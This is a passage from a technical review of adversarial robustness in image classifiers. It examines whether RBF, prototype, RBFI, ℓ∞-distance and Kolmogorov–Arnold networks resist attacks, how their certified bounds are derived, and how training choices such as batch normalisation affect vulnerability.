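| RBF, 98% accuracy | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.072 |
| RBF, 98% accuracy, noise | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.116 |
| RBF, 95% accuracy | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.063 |
| RBF, 95% accuracy, noise | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.108 |

Habib Zadeh and colleagues conclude that the RBF networks are much more resistant, but the first two attacks are weak evidence for this. They ran at a software library's default settings, with no common limit on how much they could change the images. Against the ordinary network, the one-step attack reached more wrong labels than the iterated attack. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign, and since the network had no defence, it suggests that the iterated attack was badly tuned. The iterated attack also reached almost four times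 as many wrong labels on the RBF network with 98% accuracy as on the ordinary one, though it changed the images more.

The L-BFGS results are more informative. At 98% accuracy, fooling the RBF network took about 50% more distortion than fooling the ordinary network, with or without noise in training. The averages at 95% are slightly lower, perhaps because only the easier attacks still succeeded. Some of the resulting images had begun to look like the target digit. The gain is real but moderate, similar in size to the effect of stronger weight decay on softmax regression.

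Adding noise during training helped the RBF networks under every attack, though it had done little for the maxout networks of 2014. Habib Zadeh and colleagues tend to see the noise as regularisation, and also suggest that it fills empty regions of the input space with artificial examples. Weight decay gave no consistent benefit.

The few FGSM examples that fooled an RBF network had extremely low confidence. For the version with 98% accuracy trained without noise, average confidence was about 7 × 10¹¹⁶ times higher on the original images. This fits the 2014 description, but confidences this small round to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, so a gradient attack that uses the exponential outputs may get only zero gradients. None of the four attacks was designed for the RBF layer or the rejection rule. An adaptive attack would minimise the distance dₖ to a wrong class until it fell below T.

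Most untargeted attacks on the RBF networks ended in rejection, which Habib Zadeh and colleagues count as harmless. Under the usual definition of robust accuracy, however, a rejected image is not correctly classified. Whether rejection is good enough depends on the use, since a bank can ask someone to rewrite an unreadable cheque but a self-driving car has to interpret the road signs it meets.

### Matching patches to templates

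In *Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations*, Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) moved the RBF units to the front of the network. These units compare 3 × 3 pixel patches with learned templates. A clustering algorithm chose 24 templates for MNIST and 232 for CIFAR-10 without labels. The defence rebuilds each patch as a weighted mixture of the templates, giving the best matches the most weight. It then passes the rebuilt image to a convolutional classifier trained on rebuilt images. It can also add noise to the templates, and it averages the predictions of ten runs.

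Small perturbations should mostly disappear in the rebuilding, because a patch and its perturbed copy match nearly the same templates. Nandy and colleagues support this with a bound on how much the match scores can change. For a patch z of n values, a template μ of width σ, and a perturbation of at most δ per value, the score can fall by up to

nδ²/(2σ²) + δ√n‖z − μ‖₂/σ²

They argue that both terms are negligible when δ is small and the patch is close to the template, but the width σ also matters. For a colour patch with 27 values, if δ = 8/255, ‖z − μ‖₂ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, the score can fall by 4.6, which makes the patch about a hundred times less likely under the template. The argument holds for small enough perturbations but gives no guarantee at the usual budget of 8/255.

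Nandy and colleagues report that their networks resist attacks bounded in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. They believe that their layers don't mask gradients, because maps of the pixels that most influence the network look meaningful to people. The later attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" showed that such maps are weak evidence. An adaptive attack had also broken an earlier defence, image quilting, which replaced patches with clean ones from a store of 50,000. Nandy and colleagues, by contrast, train the classifier on rebuilt images, which could help it tolerate the remaining distortion.

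### Prototype networks and a provable bound

Distance helps a defender because an attacker who moves an image by a length r changes its distance from any fixed point by at most r. Saralajew and colleagues use this to prove a robustness bound for prototype-based networks, which classify an input by comparing it with learned examples called prototypes. People can look at the prototypes, so such models are popular where users want to understand a decision.

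Modern versions usually have three parts: a deep network that extracts features, a layer that measures their similarity to the prototypes, and a final layer that computes a weighted sum of the similarities for each class. If the similarity is an exponential of the distance, the last two parts form an RBF network. Saralajew and colleagues list 13 earlier designs, eight of which measure similarity with an RBF. The first was LeNet-5, a digit recogniser from 1998.

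Their own model, which extends an earlier one called classification-by-components, also counts the absence of a feature as evidence. Component k has a centre wₖ and is detected in an image x with probability

dₖ(x) = exp(−‖x − wₖ‖/σₖ)

Each class c gives the component an importance b and a probability r that it should be present. The importances for a class sum to 1, and the class's score is

p_c(x) = Σₖ b_ck [r_ck dₖ(x) + (1 − r_ck)(1 − dₖ(x))]

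Suppose a "7" should have a sharp upper corner, with importance 0.6, and no loop, with importance 0.4. If the model detects a corner with probability 0.9 and a loop with probability 0.2, the score for "7" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.86. Multiplying out the brackets gives a weighted sum of the detection probabilities plus a constant, so this is an RBF network with restricted weights.

To derive the bound, suppose all components have the same width σ. A perturbation of length r changes every distance by at most r, so it can multiply each detection probability by at most e^(r/σ) and at least e^(−r/σ). Saralajew and colleagues assume the worst case for every component at once and solve for the r at which some wrong class could catch up with the correct one. If no class uses absence as evidence, the answer is simple. The correct class's score shrinks at most to p_y e^(−r/σ), the best wrong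 class's grows at most to p_c e^(r/σ), and no perturbation shorter than

(σ/2) · ln(p_y / p_c)

can change the label. With σ = 1, p_y = 0.6 and p_c = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.90. If the widths differ, the smallest one replaces σ.

The usual RBF unit squares the distance, which makes the bound weaker. If D is the distance to the farthest centre, the certified radius becomes

−D/3 + √(D²/9 + δ), where δ = (σ/6) · ln(p_y / p_c)

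Suppose there are two classes with one centre each, the centres are 7 apart, σ = 10, D = 10, and the correct class's score is six times the other's. The formula certifies a radius of 0.42. The boundary is flat in this case, so we can calculate its true distance, which is 1.28. The certified radius is only about a third of that because the formula assumes the worst effect on every distance at once, which no single perturbation can have.

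The logarithm is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong, so it can also serve as a training objective. Saralajew and colleagues train the model to raise the logarithm until the radius reaches a chosen limit, which makes the model robust without generating adversarial examples. Unlike a generic regulariser, this objective measures the smallest perturbation that an attacker might need.

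### Results on MNIST

Saralajew and colleagues tested shallow models, which compare raw pixels with 20 centres or prototypes, on MNIST. They attacked them with AutoAttack at sizes of 1.0 and 1.58. These must be ℓ2 budgets, because an ℓ∞ budget of 1.0 would let an attacker replace any image with any other. The results are averages over five training runs, all with squared distances:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under attack, 1.0 | Certified, 1.0 | Under attack, 1.58 |
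|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RBF network | 92.2% | 61.9% | none | 29.9% |
| Nearest prototype | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% | 44.6% |
| Components | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Components, robustness loss | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| Nearest prototype, tangent distance | 94.1% | 81.4% | 63.7% | 67.8% |
| Components, tangent distance | 95.9% | 84.5% | 0.0% | 68.5% |

The plain RBF network is closest to the model that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended. It has high clean accuracy but does worst at the larger budget. Its final layer can give a unit any weight, so it can magnify a small difference in distance into a large difference in score. This is also why the theorem does not apply to it. A response that fades with distance therefore does not make a model robust if later weights can undo the effect.

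The robustness loss raised certified accuracy from 0.2% to 15.2% but lowered accuracy under attack from 68.1% to 62.8%, so the better certificates apparently did not reflect greater resistance to attack. With unsquared distances, certified accuracy with this loss was 35.0%, but a model trained without it, using one width for all components, reached 36.0%. Saralajew and colleagues say they don't know why ordinary training produces models with such certificates.

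The best certificate comes from an older and simpler rule, which gives an image the label of its nearest prototype. Its certified radius is half the difference between the distances to the nearest wrong prototype and the nearest correct one. If these are 9 and 6, no perturbation shorter than 1.5 can change the label. The tangent distance improves this by replacing each prototype with a flat surface of related images, such as slightly rotated copies of a digit. The surface covers harmless variation that a single point cannot represent. At perturbation length 1.0, at least 63.7% of test digits are provably safe. At most 81.4% are safe, because AutoAttack fooled the model on the rest.

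A perturbation of length 1.0 is small, though. Spread evenly, it changes each pixel by only 0.036. Ge and colleagues needed an average length of 2.12 to push ordinary deep networks on MNIST to a chosen wrong label, so even undefended networks may classify many digits correctly at 1.0. Saralajew and colleagues don't compare their models' robustness with a deep network's, so their results don't show that the distance-based models are more robust.

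### Why the guarantee stops at the feature extractor

The guarantee for a shallow model covers changes to pixels because the model measures distance in pixel space. In a deep prototype network, the same proof covers only changes to the extracted features. A tiny change to the pixels, which an attacker controls, may change those features a lot.

A guarantee for the whole network also requires the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the final layers tolerate any feature change smaller than R, the whole network tolerates any pixel change smaller than R/L. With R = 1 and L = 1,000, the guaranteed radius is 0.001, which is too small to be useful. Networks built from ℓ∞-distance units avoid this problem by keeping the Lipschitz constant of every layer at 1, but they are hard to train.

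This limit also applies to the hybrids of Vidnerová and Neruda and of Habib Zadeh and colleagues. Their RBF units can recognise features that belong to no class, but an attacker may be able to move an image's features from one class's cluster into another's, and the RBF layer would then misclassify the image with high confidence. Saralajew and colleagues built deep versions of their model, which reached 87.8% accuracy on a difficult set of bird photographs, but they report no attacks on them. The deep versions measured similarity with dot products because training was unreliable with exponentials on top of deep features.

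### Other changes of family

The 2014 claim covers nonlinear families in general, so it can also be tested on other kinds of network. The k-winners-take-all activation makes a network strongly nonlinear by keeping only the k largest outputs in a layer and setting the rest to zero. With k = 2, the outputs 5, 3, 2.9 and 1 become 5, 3, 0 and 0. If a slight change to the image raises the third output to 3.01, they become 5, 0, 3.01 and 0. The network's output therefore jumps at many points, and the gradient at one point is little help in predicting the output a short distance away.

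This kind of nonlinearity is designed to mask gradients, which makes PGD less effective but doesn't remove adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues broke the activation in 2020, along with twelve other defences. They estimated the overall slope from many random points around the image instead of using the gradient at a single point, much as an attacker averages over the draws of a randomised defence.

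Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are a smoother alternative. They pass each input to a unit through a learned curve, made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots, instead of multiplying it by a learned weight as an ordinary network does. Many gentle curves could give the whole network a low Lipschitz constant, but the design does not guarantee this.

*On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Alter, Lapid and Sipper, 2024) compares Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) with ordinary networks of similar size under FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and several other standard attacks. The ℓ∞ budget was 32/255 for grey images and 8/255 for colour. Small and medium fully connected KANs were less robust than ordinary networks under iterated attacks, but large ones were markedly more robust. The number of knots and the degree of the polynomials also affected robustness.

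A benefit that appears at only one network size is hard to attribute to the learned curves. The large fully connected networks had similar parameter counts, about 36 million and 34 million, but the ordinary one had layers up to 4,096 units wide and the Kolmogorov–Arnold one up to 1,024. Depth could also matter, because gradients may fade as they pass back through eleven layers of curves. AutoAttack's random search would catch some of the resulting gradient masking, but an attack designed for these networks would be a better test.

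## Does easy training come at the price of resistance?

Several distance-based models became hard to train once they were deep. Saralajew and colleagues gave up exponentials in the deep versions of their model for this reason. Goodfellow and colleagues had the same trouble in 2014 and concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." If they were right, ordinary networks are vulnerable because of the choices that made deep learning practical, and no regulariser added afterwards is likely to remove that vulnerability.

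### Why designers keep networks close to linear

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. For a weight in an early layer, this slope includes the product of the slopes of all later layers. A sigmoid unit, which maps its input to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, has a slope of at most 0.25. Ten such units in a row can therefore shrink a gradient by a factor of a million, so the weights in the early layers barely change.

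Rectified linear units (ReLUs) avoid this because their slope is 1 whenever they are active. Maxout units have the slope of whichever linear function is largest. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process sequences such as text, carry their memory forward mostly by addition, so gradients can travel back through many steps. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers made all three behave linearly on purpose, and that people who train sigmoid networks try to keep the units in the nearly straight middle of the curve.

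The same product of slopes connects the loss to the pixels. If gradients reach a network's first layer at full strength, they usually reach the input too, and an attacker needs a steep slope at the input.

Goodfellow and colleagues therefore tried various models with quadratic units, in which the squared distance from a centre inhibits the output. These included deep RBF networks. Every model with enough inhibition to resist attack had high training error under stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights after each small batch of examples. This means that the models had failed to learn the training data, which is a different problem from overfitting. The paper does not describe these models or give figures for them, so the claim rests on a short report of failed attempts with the methods of 2014.

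### Where the gradient of an RBF unit goes

An RBF unit is hard to train when its centre starts far from the data, because there is almost no gradient to move the centre. If the unit's output is exp(−d²), where d is the distance to the centre, its slope has size 2d·exp(−d²). This is 0.74 at d = 1, 0.0007 at d = 3 and about 10⁻¹⁰ at d = 5.

In a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, nearly every random centre is far from the data. If each of a centre's 784 coordinates starts at a random value between 0 and 1, its squared distance to an MNIST digit averages about 261, because MNIST pixels are nearly all 0 or 1. The output is then about e⁻²⁶¹, and both it and its gradient round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

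A wider unit would train, but it illustrates the tension described in 2014 between easy training and resistance. Dividing the squared distance by 261 raises the output at a typical digit to 0.37, with a usable slope. But an attacker who moves every pixel by 0.25 towards the centre can then raise the output to about 0.65. The wide unit gives gradient descent a signal because it responds to distant inputs, which also means that many small changes can still add up.

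### RBFI units and substitute gradients

In *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, de Alfaro (2018) tried to escape the tension by changing both the unit and the way it learns. He describes the whole paper as a long answer to the conjectures of Goodfellow and colleagues. His RBFI unit measures distance in the ℓ∞ norm, hence the "I" for infinity:

exp(−maxᵢ (uᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ))²)

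μ is the centre, and each uᵢ sets how much input i matters. Setting uᵢ near zero makes the unit ignore input i, so the unit can cover more of the input space than one that treats every direction alike. The output is near 1 only when all the inputs that matter are close to their values in μ, so the unit resembles a logical "and". Subtracting the output from 1 gives a matching "or" unit, and the best networks alternated layers of the two.

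At any point the output depends on one input only, the one with the largest scaled distance, so small changes to many inputs cannot add up. To find how much an attacker can gain, let t be that input's distance from its target and u its scale. The slope is 2u²t·exp(−u²t²). It is largest when ut = 1/√2, where it equals

√(2/e) · u ≈ 0.86u

A small ℓ∞ perturbation can therefore change the output by up to 0.86 times the largest uᵢ per unit of perturbation, however many inputs there are. For a ReLU unit, the maximum is ‖w‖₁, which grows with the number of inputs. For an ordinary RBF unit, which uses Euclidean distance, it is 0.86‖u‖₂, which grows with the square root of the number of inputs if the scales are similar.

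De Alfaro's paper gives the RBFI value as (2/e)·max u², which is the square of the correct value. The error seems to be only in the text, because the paper reports an overall bound of 43.72 for a four-layer network with every uᵢ limited to 3. The correct formula gives at most (0.86 × 3)⁴, or about 43.8, for that network, while the printed one would allow more than 1,900.

Even the correct bound guarantees little about a whole network. For perturbations of up to ε = 0.3, a bound of 43.72 allows the outputs to change by about 13, but they only range from 0 to 1. The output of a single first-layer unit can also change a lot. With u = 3, it falls from 1 to 0.44 when one pixel moves 0.3 away from its target. De Alfaro says the bounds don't describe a network's sensitivity accurately, and he relies on experiments instead.

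These networks are even harder to train than ordinary RBF networks, because the exponential flattens the gradient and the maximum passes it to only one input. De Alfaro kept both functions when computing the output but replaced their derivatives during training. For e⁻ᶻ, whose true derivative has size e⁻ᶻ, he used 1/√(1 + z). At distances of 1, 3 and 5, the slope used in training is then 1.41, 1.90 and 1.96, so the gradient is still large enough to move a distant centre.

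For the maximum, de Alfaro passed some of the gradient to every input, multiplied by e^(−d), where d is the gap between that input's squared scaled distance and the largest one. With squared distances of 4, 3.9 and 1, the true method multiplies the gradient by 1, 0 and 0, while the substitute multiplies it by 1, 0.90 and 0.05. A step along the substitute gradient could in principle raise the loss, but he notes that common refinements of gradient descent, such as momentum, also depart from the true gradient.

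Training with substitute gradients greatly improved accuracy on MNIST. After 30 passes through the data, when accuracy had levelled off in both cases, a four-layer RBFI network with 512 units in each hidden layer reached 86.35% with true gradients and 96.79% with substitutes. A version with alternating layer types reached 96.96%. An equally large ReLU network reached 98.62%, so the RBFI network still made more than twice as many mistakes on clean digits.

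De Alfaro also found that his method could train deeper RBFI networks to 95.53% accuracy. Ordinary RBF units remained harder to train even with substitutes, which surprised him because Euclidean distance is the smoother of the two measures.

### How the attacks coped with flat gradients

De Alfaro tested the networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, after training on clean digits only:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM in ten steps | PGD | Random noise |
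|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.62% | 1.98% | 0.06% | 67.40% | 79.36% |
| Sigmoid | 96.88% | 0.71% | 0.11% | 38.78% | 56.57% |
| RBFI | 96.96% | 94.90% | 93.27% | 93.32% | 96.23% |

The ReLU row casts doubt on PGD, the attack that matters most, and so on the RBFI network's apparent success. Ten steps of FGSM fooled the ReLU network on almost every digit, while PGD, with 100 steps from each of 20 random starts, left two thirds of them correctly classified. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples that existed within the budget for almost all of those remaining digits. Its failure to fool the RBFI network is weak evidence that no such examples exist there.

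The likely cause is that this version of PGD followed the gradient itself instead of its sign. De Alfaro explains that it mostly changed the pixels with the largest gradients, whereas the sign methods change every pixel by the maximum allowed amount. Running this PGD from 100 starting points instead of 20 made no appreciable difference.

The sign methods have a different weakness against RBFI units. If they use true gradients, each of the 512 units in the first layer passes its gradient to only one pixel, so at least 272 of the 784 pixels have zero gradient and the attack leaves them unchanged. De Alfaro himself attributes the failure of these attacks to the gradient near ordinary inputs, which gives only limited information about where adversarial examples lie, a problem known as gradient masking.

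De Alfaro does not say whether the attacks used true gradients or the substitutes. He programmed the substitutes into the units, so software that computes gradients automatically would return them by default. They might help an attacker, since they don't fade with distance, but he designed them to move the units' centres, not to find the most damaging change to an image. A fairer test would give the RBFI network adversarial images made for another model, search for damaging changes without using gradients, or attack a smoothed copy of the network, but he reports none of these.

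A comparison with adversarial training raises a similar doubt. De Alfaro trained ReLU networks on PGD examples and found that they did best of all under PGD but poorly under both forms of FGSM. A network that was robust within the whole budget would resist all three attacks, so the attack used in training was probably also too weak. His claim that RBFI networks beat adversarially trained ones depends on this weak baseline.

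De Alfaro also tested whether a penalty could replace the new units. Adding the sensitivity bound to the loss of a ReLU network lowered the bound from about 275,000 to between 215 and 986, in the same range as some RBFI networks. FGSM still fooled the ReLU networks easily, and stronger penalties stopped them from learning. He concluded that penalizing sensitivity does not replace changing the network's structure. But the bound may be too loose to compare these networks, since it was similar for networks with very different measured robustness.

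### Networks built from ℓ∞ distances

A proof would settle the question that the attacks on RBFI networks left open. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, kept the ℓ∞ distance but dropped the exponential. Each unit outputs

‖x − w‖∞ + b

where w is a learned centre and b a constant. No further activation function is necessary, because the distance is already nonlinear.

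As in prototype networks, moving the input by a distance r changes every first-layer unit by at most r, so the layer's output moves by at most r in the ℓ∞ norm. The same bound applies to each later layer in turn, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, however deep it is. The argument fails for Euclidean distance because if each of 100 units changes by r, the layer's output moves by 10r.

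The certificate follows from the gap between the scores of the correct class and the runner-up. An attack of size r can lower the correct class's score and raise the runner-up's by at most r each, so a perturbation smaller than half the gap cannot change the label. If the scores are −0.50 and −0.58, the gap is 0.08 and the certified radius is 0.04, which is larger than the usual CIFAR-10 attack size of 8/255 (about 0.031). Computing the certificate takes no more computation than classifying the image.

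Because the guarantee applies to every layer, it reaches the pixels, unlike the guarantees for prototype networks on top of ordinary feature extractors.

Units that compute an ℓ∞ distance are hard to train for a different reason than Gaussian units. The slope of the distance doesn't fade, but it is nonzero only for the input that differs most from its weight, so each example adjusts only one weight in a unit with 5,120 inputs. When Zhang and colleagues trained such a network directly, less than 1% of its parameters changed in a whole pass through the data.

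They solved this by starting with a smoother distance, the ℓp norm:

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

As p grows, the ℓp norm approaches the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose an input differs from the centre by 1, 0.9 and 0.5 in three coordinates. With p = 8, the slopes are 0.73, 0.35 and 0.006, so two of the coordinates receive a useful signal. With p = 1,000, the slopes are practically 1, 0 and 0. Training began at p = 8, raised p gradually to 1,000 and ended with the true ℓ∞ distance, for which the certificate holds.

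The effect on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network was dramatic, with all robust figures at 8/255:

| Training method | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ distance throughout | 28.21% | 8.42% | 7.02% |
| Growing p | 55.63% | 35.28% | 32.56% |
| Growing p, layers start by copying their input | 56.15% | 35.96% | 32.71% |
| The same, with ℓp weight decay | 56.80% | 37.46% | 33.30% |

The ℓp weight decay in the last row penalises the norm that the units use at that stage of training. Ordinary L2 decay lowered certified accuracy from 32.71% to 29.01%. As in linear models, the benefit of a weight penalty depends on whether its norm fits the rest of the problem.

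On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the network had 98.54% clean accuracy, close to that of de Alfaro's ReLU network, and 92.64% certified accuracy, which is proven to hold against every perturbation within ε. De Alfaro's RBFI network kept 93.32% accuracy at the same ε, but only under a doubtful attack. Highly nonlinear networks can therefore be both trainable and robust, at least on simple digits.

Zhang and colleagues also put a small ordinary network on top of the distance layers. Those layers pass on at most ε of change, so the small network only has to tolerate changes of up to ε in its inputs. Conventional methods can check this by calculating the range of values each unit could take. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 35.42%, but clean accuracy fell to 50.80%.

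### Robust networks that training missed

A certified accuracy of 33% might reflect a limit of the architecture or a failure of training. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, separated the two by giving a two-layer network one hidden unit for each training image, centred on that image. The second layer can then make each class's score minus the distance from the input to the nearest training image in that class.

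If any two images of different classes are more than 2r apart, every training image has a gap of at least 2r between its best and second-best class, so the network can certify all of them up to a radius of r. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual budget, and for MNIST it is 0.369. So a network with perfect certified accuracy on either training set exists and is easy to write down.

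The construction covers only the training images. It amounts to looking up the nearest stored picture, which would be a poor way to recognise new photographs. But it proves that the architecture can represent a robust solution for the training images, so poor results on those images are a failure of optimisation.

Certifying an image at 8/255 requires a gap of 16/255, but the earlier method's hinge loss set its threshold at 80/255. Only 1.62% of the training images reached that threshold, and the share was still below 2.5% after 4,000 passes through the data. Because almost every image fell short, minimizing the loss mostly meant increasing the average gap, regardless of which images were close to being certifiable.

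The smoothing caused the problem. With d inputs, a layer of ℓp distances can magnify an ℓ∞ perturbation by up to d^(1/p), and these factors multiply across layers. For the six-layer network at p = 8, the bound on the total magnification is about 568, compared with 1 at p = ∞. Early in training, the network could therefore produce large gaps that implied little robustness. The gaps shrank as p grew, but by then the gradients were too sparse to correct the weights.

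Zhang and colleagues changed the loss but not the architecture. Early in training, they relied on cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which keeps widening the gap rather than stopping at a fixed threshold. As p grew, they reduced its weight to zero and relied on a capped hinge loss, so that misclassified images no longer affected training, which then focused on images that could still be made safe. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%, with 54.30% clean accuracy and 41.84% under 100 steps of PGD. At 16/255, certified accuracy rose from 19.28% to 29.04%.

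The best figure the paper listed for certified conventional networks at 8/255 was 34.97%. The distance network lost its advantage at the smaller budget of 2/255, where it reached 54.12% and a conventional network reached 60.5%.

The two papers support the hope expressed in 2014 that better optimisation would make more nonlinear models usable. Changes in training alone raised the certified accuracy of essentially the same architecture from 7% to 40%. The distance network still correctly classifies about 33 percentage points fewer clean images than the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, although its certified accuracy is only four points below that network's accuracy under AutoAttack.

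### Linear but not steep

These results concern models that are highly nonlinear by design. Adversarial training makes ordinary networks more linear, whereas we would expect it to make them less linear if too much linearity made them vulnerable. In 2019 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around each input, so that the loss changes almost linearly as the input moves. They then penalised curvature directly, without generating full adversarial examples, and reported robustness comparable to adversarial training's. In the same year, Qin and colleagues also improved robustness by training networks to be more linear near their inputs.

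For a small perturbation δ, the loss after the attack satisfies

J(x + δ) ≤ J(x) + |δ · ∇ₓJ(x)| + γ

where γ is the largest error within the budget that someone would make by extending the slope at x in a straight line. The middle term measures steepness and the last one measures the departure from linearity. A robust network needs all three terms to be small. A network with a large γ can look safe to FGSM and fail under PGD, which is how training on one-step attacks goes wrong.

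A small γ does not by itself make a model resistant to attack. The earlier linear model with 784 weights of 0.05 has a perfectly straight score, but it is easy to attack because that score is steep. With weights of 0.005 it would be just as linear, and the same attack would shift its score only a tenth as far. A resistant network needs both a gentle slope near each image and scores that still differ clearly between classes.

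Penalising curvature can reduce steepness indirectly, because a loss can never fall below zero. Suppose the loss at a training image is J and the curvature nearby is at most c. If the slope were too steep, moving downhill would take the loss below zero before it flattened out, so the slope in ℓ2 can be at most √(2cJ). With J = 0.02, the slope can be as large as 2 when c = 100, but only 0.2 when c = 1. If a network fits its training images well and its loss has little curvature around them, the loss must be nearly flat there.

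The 2014 explanation holds in this more limited form. The maxout scores that Goodfellow and colleagues traced along the FGSM direction were visibly piecewise linear, but the lines were steep, and the predictions became extreme as ε grew. They also note that a shallow linear model cannot be constant near its training points and still give different points different outputs, while a network with a hidden layer can. A network that does this is flat, and so locally linear, around each training point, but its output changes between points, so it must be nonlinear across the space as a whole.

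The paper ends by calling for optimisation methods that produce models "whose behavior is more locally stable", which describes adversarially trained networks well. But the later evidence contradicts the idea that a robust network needs unusual nonlinear units. The universal approximation theorem, which Goodfellow and colleagues cite, already implied that an ordinary ReLU network can represent a stable function, although standard training doesn't produce one.

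### Which solution gradient descent picks

A large network can fit its training data in many ways, some far more fragile than others. Researchers call a training method's tendency to favour some of these solutions its implicit bias. This bias is present even when the loss contains no penalty term, and it is usually welcome because the solutions it favours tend to generalise well.

A simple geometric example shows how the favoured solution can be fragile. It has 100 orthogonal training examples in 10,000 dimensions, each a vector of length 100, with half in each class. The best linear classifier adds up the examples of one class and subtracts those of the other. It classifies all 100 correctly, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of just over 10 can flip any of them, because the attacker moves a little against every example's contribution at once and the small effects add up.

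A ReLU network can do much better on the same data. Give it one hidden unit per example, with the output

max(0, 2(xᵢ · x)/10,000 − 1)

and add or subtract that output according to the example's class. At its own example the unit outputs 1, and at every other example it outputs 0. A perturbation shorter than 50 can neither switch off the correct unit nor switch on another, so every label is safe up to a distance five times greater. The threshold makes the difference, because it stops small contributions from adding up.

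In 2022 Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir studied two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that when the training examples are nearly orthogonal and few relative to the number of dimensions, training converges to networks that small ℓ2 perturbations can fool, even though networks that withstand much larger perturbations exist. MNIST is very different, with 60,000 training images in a space where at most 784 vectors can be mutually orthogonal.

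In 2023, Frei and colleagues replaced the single examples with clusters. Each class consists of several clusters, and the centres of different clusters are nearly uncorrelated. The researchers proved that the implicit bias of gradient flow leads a two-layer ReLU network to classify new points from these clusters accurately but also leaves it vulnerable to small perturbations, even though a much more robust ReLU network exists. Because the network generalises well, overfitting in the usual sense can't explain the vulnerability.

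This gives a specific reason to doubt generic regularisers. A method that only strengthens the preference for solutions with good clean accuracy may also strengthen the preference for fragile ones. This explanation differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute the vulnerability to fragile features in the data. Here the data would support a robust classifier with the same clean accuracy, but training produces a fragile one instead.

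A different activation function can change which network training finds. In 2024 Min and Vidal studied the same kind of clustered data, but replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version that raises the unit's output to a power and rescales it. Their analysis indicates that gradient flow then leads to a network that generalises and resists much larger perturbations.

The reason is easiest to see early in training, when each unit turns towards the direction that gives the largest total response to its class. Suppose a class has four clusters whose centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. A unit of length 1 that points midway between the centres responds to each with 0.5, for a total of 2. If it points at one centre, it responds with 1 to that centre and 0 to the others, for a total of 1. An ordinary ReLU unit therefore responds more strongly when it points midway between all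 four. If the activation cubes each response, the totals become 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 and 1, so the unit responds more strongly when it specialises in one cluster. Specialised units behave much like the thresholded units in the robust network above.

Min and Vidal's result fits the 2014 claim better than most of the experiments do, because a more nonlinear unit leads to robustness under standard training, with no new optimisation method. But it applies to two-layer networks with small starting weights and neatly separated clusters. The centres of real image classes are far from uncorrelated, since photographs of cats and dogs, for example, have much in common. The theory therefore shows that changing the activation can improve robustness, but it cannot predict by how much on CIFAR-10.

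### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation allows a more direct test of whether easier training reduces resistance to adversarial examples, because researchers can train a network with or without it. For each batch of training examples, it shifts each unit's values by subtracting their average, divides them by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. This often lets networks train faster, at higher learning rates and with more layers.

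The division can also magnify an attack. If a unit's values vary by only 0.01 across the batch, normalisation multiplies them by about 100, along with any change that an attacker causes. The same problem arose in boundary tilting when Tanay and Griffin rescaled pixels that hardly vary. Zhang and colleagues therefore used only the subtraction in their ℓ∞-distance networks. Subtracting a fixed number keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1, which their guarantee requires, but dividing by a small number raises it.

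*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary image classifiers with and without batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10, adding it to an eight-layer VGG network raised clean accuracy from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 52.9% to 35.7%. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 92.60% to 94.46%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 27.1% to 10%.

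Galloway and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 on images rescaled to a variance of 1. For CIFAR-10, this is about 2/255 on the original pixel scale, roughly a quarter of the usual budget. The networks without batch normalisation were therefore less fragile than the others but not robust by the usual standard. The researchers say they did not intend the tests as a formal security evaluation, and a stronger attack could change the size of the gap between networks with and without batch normalisation.

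A second set of CIFAR-10 experiments, with longer training, bears directly on the tension between training and resistance:

| Layers | Clean, without | Clean, with | PGD, without | PGD, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.29% | 90.49% | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| 11 | 90.4% | 91.19% | 53.7% | 43.8% |
| 13 | 91.74% | 93.0% | 40.3% | 28.5% |
| 16 | not trainable | 92.8% | – | 28.9% |
| 19 | not trainable | 92.65% | – | 30.0% |

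With standard weight initialisation, networks without batch normalisation could be trained with at most 13 layers, and one of ten attempts at that depth failed. Batch normalisation made 16 and 19 layers trainable, but none of these deeper networks was as robust as the shallower ones without it. The networks with batch normalisation also had a higher initial learning rate in this comparison, so the gaps in robustness at each depth don't come from normalisation alone. The gap was similar in the first comparison, which used equal learning rates.

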